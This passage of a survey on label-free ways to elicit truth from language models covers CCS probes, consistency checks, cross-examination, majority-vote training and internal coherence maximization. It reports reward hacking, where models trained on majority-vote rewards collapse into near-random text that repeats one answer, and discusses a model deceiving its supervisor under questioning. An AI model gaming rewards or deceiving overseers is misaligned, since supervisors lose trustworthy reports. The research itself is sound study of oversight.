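| Dataset | CCS, answer word | Principal component, answer word | CCS, full stop | Principal component, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
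| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

At the answer word, CCS and the principal component perform almost equally well, as Emmons would expect. At the full stop, the principal component is close to guessing on three datasets, while CCS still works. On those datasets, some difference other than truth must vary more between the paired texts. CCS can reject such a difference because its consistency requirement is stricter. A pair at positions 3 and 1 has the same gap as a pair at 1 and −1, so both pairs count equally towards the principal component. But the texts at 3 and 1 are on the same side of the centre, so the probe would classify both as true, and the consistency loss penalizes that. Schouten and Bloem's methods, which measure relative consistency and have an exact solution, scored 93–99% on the same three datasets.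 They also do not depend on random starting points, which make CCS unreliable on some data.

EleutherAI found less support for consistency in a harder test. It used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". The researchers trained probes on Alice's easier questions and tested them on Bob's harder ones, while varying the weights of the variance and consistency terms. Averaged over all layers, the best settings gave negation consistency no weight and reached an AUROC of 0.648. An equal mix of variance and consistency, which is equivalent to the principal component, scored 0.611, and a simple probe built from correct labels scored 0.63. The differences were small, and the contrast pairs were unlike the fine-tuning texts. Still, the consistency term did not help probes in this test transfer from truthful to untruthful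 contexts, which is what a truth probe is meant to do.

### Adding more rules of logic

Consistency under negation is a weak constraint. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that many mutually perpendicular probes have both a low CCS loss and high accuracy, so doing well on both does not identify one direction as the model's own representation of truth. Truth also obeys rules about "and", "or" and "if", and a search that used them might leave fewer candidates.

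*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives a way to measure violations of all such rules at once. It calls a list of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce it, and measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent list. For the outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15. If the distance is twice the squared error, the incoherence is 2 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.01, which equals the CCS consistency loss.

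The general measure can detect errors that checking negations misses. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to "tomorrow will be warm", 0.6 to "tomorrow will be rainy" and 0.2 to "tomorrow will be warm and rainy". Each probability could be consistent with the one the probe gives to the statement's negation. But together they imply that the probability of "warm or rainy" is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible. Hess and Levine proposed training probes on groups of related statements like these, but reported no results with language models. They also had no obvious replacement for the confidence loss for groups of more than two statements.

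Hänni, writing for a research team, had already proposed a more general approach, which was to list the relations that a concept must satisfy and then search the model for a feature that satisfies them. For truth, one of these relations would be that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. The team had not yet run the experiments. Hänni expected ordinary language to cause difficulties, because it is hard to write sentences that make a model treat "A implies B", "A and B" and "B, supposing that A" as different claims. He suggested starting with carefully chosen statements, such as claims that the height of a famous building lies within a certain range.

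*CCS on compound sentences* tested whether CCS works on sentences that combine two answers to a question from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with each trained probe tested on the kind of sentence it was trained on.

| Type of sentence | Random probe | CCS | Linear probe with correct labels |
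|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 65 | 76 | 98 |
| Two answers joined by "and" | 57 | 75 | 97 |
| Two answers joined by "or" | 55 | 60 | 97 |

CCS handled "and" almost as well as single answers but did little better than a random probe on "or". This may be partly because "or" is ambiguous and sometimes excludes the case where both parts are true. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. The probe trained with correct labels classified the same sentences almost perfectly, so the activations contained the information that CCS failed to find.

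The same work proposes new loss terms for compound sentences but does not test them. One term would require the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B. This is correct when the probe is certain about both parts. Otherwise it is correct only when A and B are independent, and two answers to the same question often are not. Hess and Levine's measure avoids this problem because it requires only that some probability distribution fit all the outputs.

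Two other papers extend the consistency criterion. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) applies it to ordering items instead of answering yes or no. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) used a richer rule to check probes after training. They paired safe statements with harmful opposites, some formed by adding "not", and completed each statement with both "Yes" and "No". A probe can be consistent on each statement and still give high scores to both members of a pair. The paper's contradiction index is 0.77 when the two scores are 0.85 and 0.88, and 0.20 when they are 0.92 and 0.14. Among the 16 models tested, instruction-tuned models were more stable when a statement's meaning was reversed, and larger models separated safe from harmful statements more accurately. The study did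 not test whether training on the richer rule would give a better probe.

So far, richer logic has given researchers better ways to describe and measure consistency, but it has not been shown to improve their ability to find truth. There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that consistency could be enough. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats coherence as a requirement for saying that a model has beliefs at all, because an incoherent model would not represent the world in roughly one way. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which claims are true, but the paper considers it too weak to identify beliefs by itself. Hänni describes a similar problem in searching for a model's preferences among gambles. A feature that ranks gambles by expected money obeys all the rules of rational preference, but so does one that ranks them by the expected value of any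 other quantity, so obeying the rules doesn't show that a feature represents what the model actually prefers.

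## The case for consistency under paraphrase and cross-examination

Someone who saw an accident can describe it in any order and can usually answer unexpected questions about it, but someone who made the story up has to invent an answer to each new question, and sooner or later two of those answers conflict. Burns and colleagues had this kind of test in mind when they included cross-examination in their third property. A strong model that reports what it has learned about the world should give compatible answers however the supervisor asks, whereas further questions should lead to contradictions if it has invented an answer.

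These tests can rule out concepts that pass the negation test in CCS. In the example of the hundred marked answers, rewriting a long answer in half as many words would change the length rule's output but not whether the answer is true. It is harder to say whether questioning would also expose a supervisor simulator.

### Scoring the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general form of such a test. The researcher finds questions whose true answers must have a known relation to each other, asks the model each one separately, and looks for answers that break the relation. At least one of those answers must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

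They applied four checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were recent models at the time. Each check produces a score from 0 (fully consistent) to 1. The last two columns show how often the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Score | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings *A*₁, *A*₂, … of one question get the same probability | $\max_{i,j}\lvert P(A_i)-P(A_j)\rvert$ | 31% | 13% |
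| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | $\lvert P(A)+P(\text{not }A)-1\rvert$ | 53% | 11% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so in the forecasts | $(1-\rho)/2$ | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | $\sqrt{\lvert P(A\mid B)P(B)-P(B\mid A)P(A)\rvert}$ | 69% | 59% |

For example, if three wordings of a question get probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75, the score for rewording is 0.25. In the third check, ρ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when the forecasts always move in the right direction, such as when the predicted number of people who have climbed Everest rises every year. The failure rate for Bayes' rule is high partly because the score uses a square root, so two products that differ by only 0.04 score 0.2.

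Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten checks on a common scale by treating the model as a bookmaker. Its forecasts are the prices of bets, and the score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and its negation the probability *q*, the score is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

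Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, even though both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1, because a discrepancy matters more when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1.

*Cycle consistency* tests a model by having it reverse its own work. For example, a model might translate a sentence into French, then translate it back without seeing the original. The score is the similarity between the first sentence and the last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes DuPO, a 2025 method that rewards a model for recovering its input from its output. The check detects lost information but misses some errors. A model that swapped the French words for "left" and "right" in both directions would return the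 original sentence exactly, and so would one that left the sentence in English.

### Cross-examining a model

The checks above use relations that the researcher chose in advance, whereas the questions in cross-examination depend on earlier answers. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) automated cross-examination in *LM vs LM*, using two language models or one model with two sets of instructions. The examinee makes a claim, such as that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks questions about the claim, may ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. When asked directly who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

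Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question datasets. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that were wrong with the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. The table shows the results when GPT-3 was both the examiner and the model being examined. The simpler methods included asking the model whether it was sure and using the probability it assigned to its answer. The scores for rejecting every claim can be calculated from the share of wrong claims.

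| Dataset | Wrong claims | F1, reject every claim | F1, best simpler method | F1, one examination | F1, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20% | 33.6 | 56.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 26% | 41.0 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 66.6 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 56% | 71.9 | 64.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Cross-examination beat the simpler methods on every dataset. But on the last two, where GPT-3 was wrong at least half the time, one examination was hardly better than rejecting everything. ChatGPT did better in both roles. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations gave an F1 of 85.4 on PopQA, compared with about 70.5 for rejecting everything.

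Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the success to the follow-up questions. F1 on Natural Questions was 68.3 without them and 78.0 with the full method, which uses three examinations. But a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, so most of that difference may come from repeating the examination.

They also told the models to give false answers, and then examined those claims. A majority vote across three examinations rejected 76% to 99% of them, depending on the model and dataset. This is some evidence that questioning can reveal a falsehood when the model has better information. However, many of the claims were absurd, such as that the town of Fontenay is in Antarctica, and nothing in the experiment encouraged the examinee to defend them. A model that had learned to deceive its supervisor might plan its later answers to fit the first.

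Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations to see why some failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given wrong answers to its questions. In one case the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it answered eight again and added that three edges meet at each one, which is true of a cube. They suggest that in such cases the model has stored a large set of false facts that are consistent with one another. Asking more questions about those facts would not reveal the error.

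### Consistency and accuracy can come apart

Very accurate models can still be inconsistent. A supervisor who demanded perfect consistency would have to reject Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns, for which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Leela's ratings of the same position in different orientations differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

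When answers conflict, it is also unclear which one to keep. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that sort short texts into categories. One dataset contains users' requests in 150 narrow categories, grouped into ten broad ones. Joy asked each system to choose directly among all 150. He also asked for the probability of each broad category, and of each narrow category given its broad one. Multiplying the two probabilities should reproduce the direct answer. For example, if a request has a 60% chance of concerning banking, and a banking request has a 50% chance of concerning a transfer, the chance of a transfer should be 30%.

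Neither system came close to passing. Switching from the direct answers to the reconstructed ones lowered Jev's accuracy on this dataset by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. The inconsistency showed that something was wrong in both systems, but a supervisor without correct labels couldn't have known that the direct answers were more accurate for Jev and less accurate for Laya.

Conversely, consistent answers can be useless. As in CCS, answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation check, and Paleka and colleagues point out that it also satisfies the paraphrase check. It fails a check on conditional probabilities, which requires P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

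This may help explain why some checks predict accuracy much better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared the predictions of forecasters built from 2024 models with what later happened, measuring accuracy by the average squared error of the probabilities. Across forecasters, failures on the conditional check correlated with error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.13 for rewording, and 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, so on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent under negation tended to be less accurate.

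All ten checks together correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 and 0.49. Some of this is because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam, which doesn't test consistency, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38. A supervisor could therefore use consistency as one sign of which model to trust, but much of its value may come from identifying the more capable model. In the weak-to-strong problem, the supervisor has to choose among concepts within one model, so capability is the same for every candidate.

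Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that also forecast related questions, then adjusted its probabilities to make them consistent with each other. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious failures under rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

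### What agreement between witnesses proves

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that agreement could justify a belief even if no witness was credible alone. But later work on probability, notably by Erik Olsson and by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, shows that agreement is evidence only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone. Witnesses are independent if, once we know the truth, knowing one's report doesn't help us predict another's.

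Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that each of two independent witnesses is right 70% of the time. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}\approx 0.84$$

If the second witness always copies the first, their agreement leaves the probability at 70%. The table includes a case in between.

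| How often the second witness copies the first | How often they agree | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84% |
| Half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

As agreement across rewordings becomes more common, it also becomes less informative. A model may give the same answer to every rewording of a question because it has strong evidence for that answer, or because it recognizes the question each time and repeats the same mistake.

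Credibility matters just as much. On a yes-or-no question, if two independent witnesses are each right half the time, an answer they agree on is also right only half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, an agreed answer is right only 31% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because independent errors seldom coincide. If each witness is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of nine wrong answers at random, an agreed answer is right 80% of the time. This is one reason agreement works well for mathematics problems with numerical answers.

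A model's answers to two prompts come from the same parameters and training data, so they can hardly be fully independent. Repeated samples from one prompt are independent random draws, but from the same set of tendencies. So when a question has two possible answers, the majority of enough samples will be right if the model answers that question correctly more than half the time, and wrong if it does so less than half the time (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

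Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and benefit very differently from repeated sampling. Suppose one is right 70% of the time on every question, while the other is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Taking the majority answer over many samples raises the first model's accuracy to nearly 100% but leaves the second at 70%.

Rewording the question should make the answers somewhat more independent. Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious inconsistencies between rewordings, so the wording itself influenced the forecasts. But the questions were about the future, so the experiment could not show how often two wordings led to the same error, which the witness calculation requires. The octahedron example shows that a false belief can persist when the question changes.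 A supervisor would need to know how common such beliefs are on tasks that people can't check.

### Which rewordings ask the same question

A rewording test also relies on the two questions having the same answer. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword forecasting questions and checked the results by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some changes in meaning. In one of their examples, the original question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and the reworded version has "before 2035". Some readers would count a fall during 2035 only in the first case, so a careful forecaster could reasonably give the two questions slightly different probabilities.

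Paleka and colleagues had another language model check whether groups of questions were related in the intended way. This makes large tests practical, but it shifts the supervision problem to the checking model, whose judgement of meaning the supervisor must now trust. Joy notes a related difficulty with his sorting task. Asking a system to assume a broad category changes both the instructions and the list of options, so some of the disagreement may reflect a different reading of the question.

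The problem is worse on technical subjects. Two mathematical statements can be equivalent even if the proof is long and difficult. A model that accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake, but a supervisor who doesn't know the proof can't use the pair as a test. The supervisor can safely use only rewordings that people can recognize as equivalent, and these tend to be superficial. Superficial rewordings are also the most likely to produce the same error twice. Questions that differ more provide more independent evidence, but they are also more likely to be about something else.

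### Consistency as a training reward

So far, consistency has mostly served to select among existing answers or models. A developer can also train a model to be more consistent, which is riskier because the training may raise consistency without raising accuracy. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With a majority-vote reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer among the samples and 0 otherwise, so the training needs no correct labels.

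*TTRL* (2025) reported that a model trained in this way on unlabelled test questions can become more accurate than its initial majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and tested the model on competition problems outside the training data. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers.

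On the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. When the researchers read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because all the samples agree. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, show a milder case from another model trained by majority vote. It correctly worked out that the answer to a fractions problem was 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

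Other methods reward confidence directly, usually by rewarding low *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different outputs. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) first groups sampled answers by meaning, so that different phrasings of one answer count together. If *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and about 0.50 nats when they split 80/20 between two meanings. The method relies on earlier evidence that models tend to be more accurate when it is low.

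Short training of this kind can work well. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reported that a few steps on a single unlabelled example did as well as reinforcement learning with large amounts of supervision. But in an experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a small model trained for low entropy soon produced the same character for every prompt. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that such rewards help mainly at the start of training, and do little for models already trained to follow instructions.

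He and colleagues compared many of these rewards in 2026 and found the same rise and fall in all of them. How soon the collapse came depended mainly on the model before training, and much less on the method. They explain this as *sharpening*, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. This helps if the model's confident answers are usually right. They found no collapse on small datasets and consider the rewards useful there.

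Some of the failures are confident errors on individual questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training a model on one question with a majority-vote reward drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Consistency training is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a supervisor most needs help.

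Encouraging the model to keep trying different answers only partly solves this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that encouraging all answers equally never changes their order of popularity. It can stop the right answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one. In the paper's experiment on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of single answers.

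Zhang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit by having another model rephrase each training question. The majority answer to each version of a question determined the reward for answers to the other version. After training on a standard set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.7% on a test of school arithmetic, compared with 89.8% after ordinary majority-vote training. Most of this gain came from having more questions, since ordinary majority voting on the original and rephrased questions together, with no comparison between them, scored 93.5%. On a harder training set, the rewording method also collapsed, but a different version, in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplied the majority answers, remained stable.

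Separating the labels from the model being trained seems to matter more than the rewording. Shafayat and colleagues also prevented collapse by taking majority answers from the original model once and keeping them fixed. This method selects labels by consistency and then trains on them, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the majority answer. They also delayed collapse by training only on the one-third of questions with the strongest majorities. Stopping before the collapse worked too, but they needed some correct answers to find the right moment.

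Majority-vote training can correct a wrong majority, as *TTRL* implies. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how training on one question affects the model's answers to others. Each training step combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the right labels reinforce one another. After 20 training steps, a model's majority answer was right on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong, although the model had not trained on those problems.

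Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by reversing some correct labels, either at random or according to the length of the answer. They compared the resulting training step with the one correct labels would produce, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the direction unchanged (an estimated 1.01). Reversing 20% by length reduced the score to 0.29, and reversing 31% by length reduced it to −0.13. The errors in real majority votes on mathematics problems behaved like the random ones. Training with correct answers still did better in the end, raising majority-vote accuracy on one test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training.

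This is the witness argument applied to questions instead of witnesses. Errors cancel only if they are unrelated, and Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail when many errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception. A model trained on human writing is likely to share some of its supervisor's misconceptions, and consistency training would then make it more confident in them.

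## The case for coherence across a whole set of labels

A language model that reads a dozen film reviews, each labeled by whether the critic liked the film, can usually label the next review correctly. Random labels would not help it predict the next one. When labels follow a concept the model understands, it can predict each label from the others, even if the examples are logically unrelated. Majority voting misses this information because it compares answers to one question at a time.

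Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a label-free method from Wen and colleagues, uses this idea. It searches for the labels that a pretrained model can best predict from one another, subject to a few rules of logic. The researcher can then fine-tune the model on these labels or put them in a prompt as worked examples.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims to mark "True" or "False". A claim may be that a solution to a maths problem is right, or that one chatbot reply is more helpful than another. To score a set of labels, the researcher takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability it gives to the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

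$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \ln P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the rest of } D\right)$$

Here *D* is the labelled dataset, *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ is its label. The sum is never above zero and is closest to zero when every label is easy to predict.

Marking every claim "True" can also score well, because a model that has seen nothing but "True" will expect it again. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty that counts contradictions. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. The full score is

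$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where 𝓘(*D*) is the penalty and α is the weight on mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
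4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means making them pass without fixing the code. Claims 1 and 2 must logically have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The example has no numbers, so the probabilities in this table are invented. The penalty formula counts each contradiction twice, once from each side.

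| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × mutual predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |

The first row has the highest score. The second row reverses every label, so it is just as consistent, but it doesn't fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless". CCS can't choose between these opposite readings, but ICM can, because its labels are ordinary words whose meanings the model has already learned. In the third row, the labels favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so neither pair helps predict the other.

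Without the penalty, the last row would tie with the first. If its labels were slightly more predictable, at 0.95 each, its score would be −14.3, the highest despite its contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

### Searching for the best labels

Even 100 claims have about 10³⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM borrows from *simulated annealing*, which improves a solution through small changes and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, mostly at the beginning, to avoid getting stuck. The search works as follows:

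1. Pick a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the labels so far. The choice strongly favours unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to labelled ones, but it can also fall on a claim that already has a label.
3. Repair any contradictions. For each contradictory pair, compare the consistent ways of labelling it and take the one with the highest score.
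4. Keep the new labels if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and *T* is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only a 2% chance at the thousandth. The repair comes before the decision to keep or reject a new label because a correct label may contradict several wrong ones, and the repair gives the search a chance to change those instead of discarding the new label.

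The random start also matters. With no initial examples, the model was close to guessing. Labelling the whole dataset at the outset, either at random or with zero-shot predictions, often trapped the search in a poor solution. When Wen and colleagues started with only wrong labels, using TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps can correct the initial labels.

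Mutual predictability is closely related to coherence in the strict sense, which is the joint probability of all the labels. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) had already proposed choosing labels by joint probability in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. To calculate joint probability, the model predicts the first label from no others, the second from the first, and so on, whereas for mutual predictability it predicts each label from all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability to the pseudo-likelihood, a substitute for joint probability that is used in statistical physics because it is easier to compute. Mutual predictability and joint probability nearly agree when further examples hardly change the model's predictions.

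Joint probability and mutual predictability can differ on small sets. Suppose a model assigns probability 70% to two related claims both being true, 20% to both being false, and 5% to each mixed case. "Both true" then scores 3.5 times as high as "both false" on joint probability. Mutual predictability instead multiplies the probabilities of each label given the other. If one claim is true, the other is true with probability 0.93, and if one is false, the other is false with probability 0.80. The products are 0.87 and 0.64, so "both true" scores only 1.4 times as high. Mutual predictability is more sensitive to whether labels fit together than to which of two coherent sets is more plausible.

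### How well ICM works

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of three main tasks. In GSM8K, the model marks proposed solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test questions, including those for the author gender task, on which people scored 60%.

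| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

Before fine-tuning, the same models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca with a zero-shot prompt. ICM came within about a point of correct labels wherever such labels existed. On Alpaca, it beat noisy human labels, which came from a single annotator per example, while the test used the majority view of four annotators. That result is weak evidence about how ICM would compare with careful human labels.

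CCS did worse than ICM on all three tasks, even though Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and the better of the two ways to read its output. But the ICM figures come from fine-tuning the model, which can raise accuracy whatever the source of the labels, whereas CCS only fits a probe.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels simply do little harm on these tasks. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. As worked examples in a prompt, the ICM labels gave much better results. ICM's errors are mostly ones that the model would make anyway, so they probably do little additional harm. That would reconcile this result with the finding of Burns and colleagues that students overcome random errors more easily than systematic ones. But training on ICM's labels can't correct the model's own misunderstandings,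 because the labels repeat them.

### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used the approach to train a chat assistant. Developers usually train a *reward model* on human comparisons of replies, then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with model-generated labels. Real conversations can be thousands of words long, so a prompt can't hold many of them, and the researchers designed a faster variant of ICM for such data. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all parts but one, and relabels the remaining part. Where labels conflict, it uses the most confident prediction. This variant doesn't calculate the full score or use the acceptance rule.

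In the first version of the work, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons against a counterpart trained with the help of human labels. In a later version, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

The reward models themselves show more clearly where human labels still help. With 5,000 pairs of replies, the label-free reward model's average accuracy on a standard test rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Training on the same number of high-quality human labels gave slightly lower accuracy with Haiku but higher accuracy with Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, one about chat and one about maths, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. It had apparently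 learned something from the human labels that its own predictions could not supply. With both models, however, the label-free method with 5,000 pairs outperformed training on only 512 human labels.

### What the rules of logic contribute

Removing the consistency rules lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that the method's success comes mostly from mutual predictability, and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse. They also suggested that predictable labels obey many looser, probabilistic regularities that nobody could write down as rules.

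A small reimplementation, mychiffonn's *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, had less favourable results. It left out the repair step and labelled 100 TruthfulQA examples with 56% to 60% accuracy over four runs. It also used a different model, so the low accuracy may have other causes.

Gadetsky and colleagues encountered the same collapse when they fine-tuned a model to raise joint probability. They added a reward for using each possible answer equally often across the dataset, instead of logical rules. On 13 language tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 83.1%, compared with 90.1% after fine-tuning on correct labels. The reward suits datasets with roughly balanced answers. If a supervisor were looking for a few dangerous programs among thousands of safe ones, the reward would push the model to label too many programs dangerous.

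### A simpler method does almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which of four ICM components matter: starting from random labels, reusing the model's own predictions as examples, preferring confident predictions, and enforcing consistency. They did not search for mutual predictability. The table shows how much of the gap to correct labels two of their methods closed, as a range across datasets. For prompting, the gap runs from zero-shot accuracy to the accuracy of a long prompt with correct labels. For fine-tuning, it runs from the accuracy of the untrained model to that of a model fine-tuned on correct labels.

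| Source of labels | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what the claims look like and that it should answer "True" or "False". On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of a prompt with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy never rose above about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones. On author gender, random labels made the model less accurate than it was with no examples.

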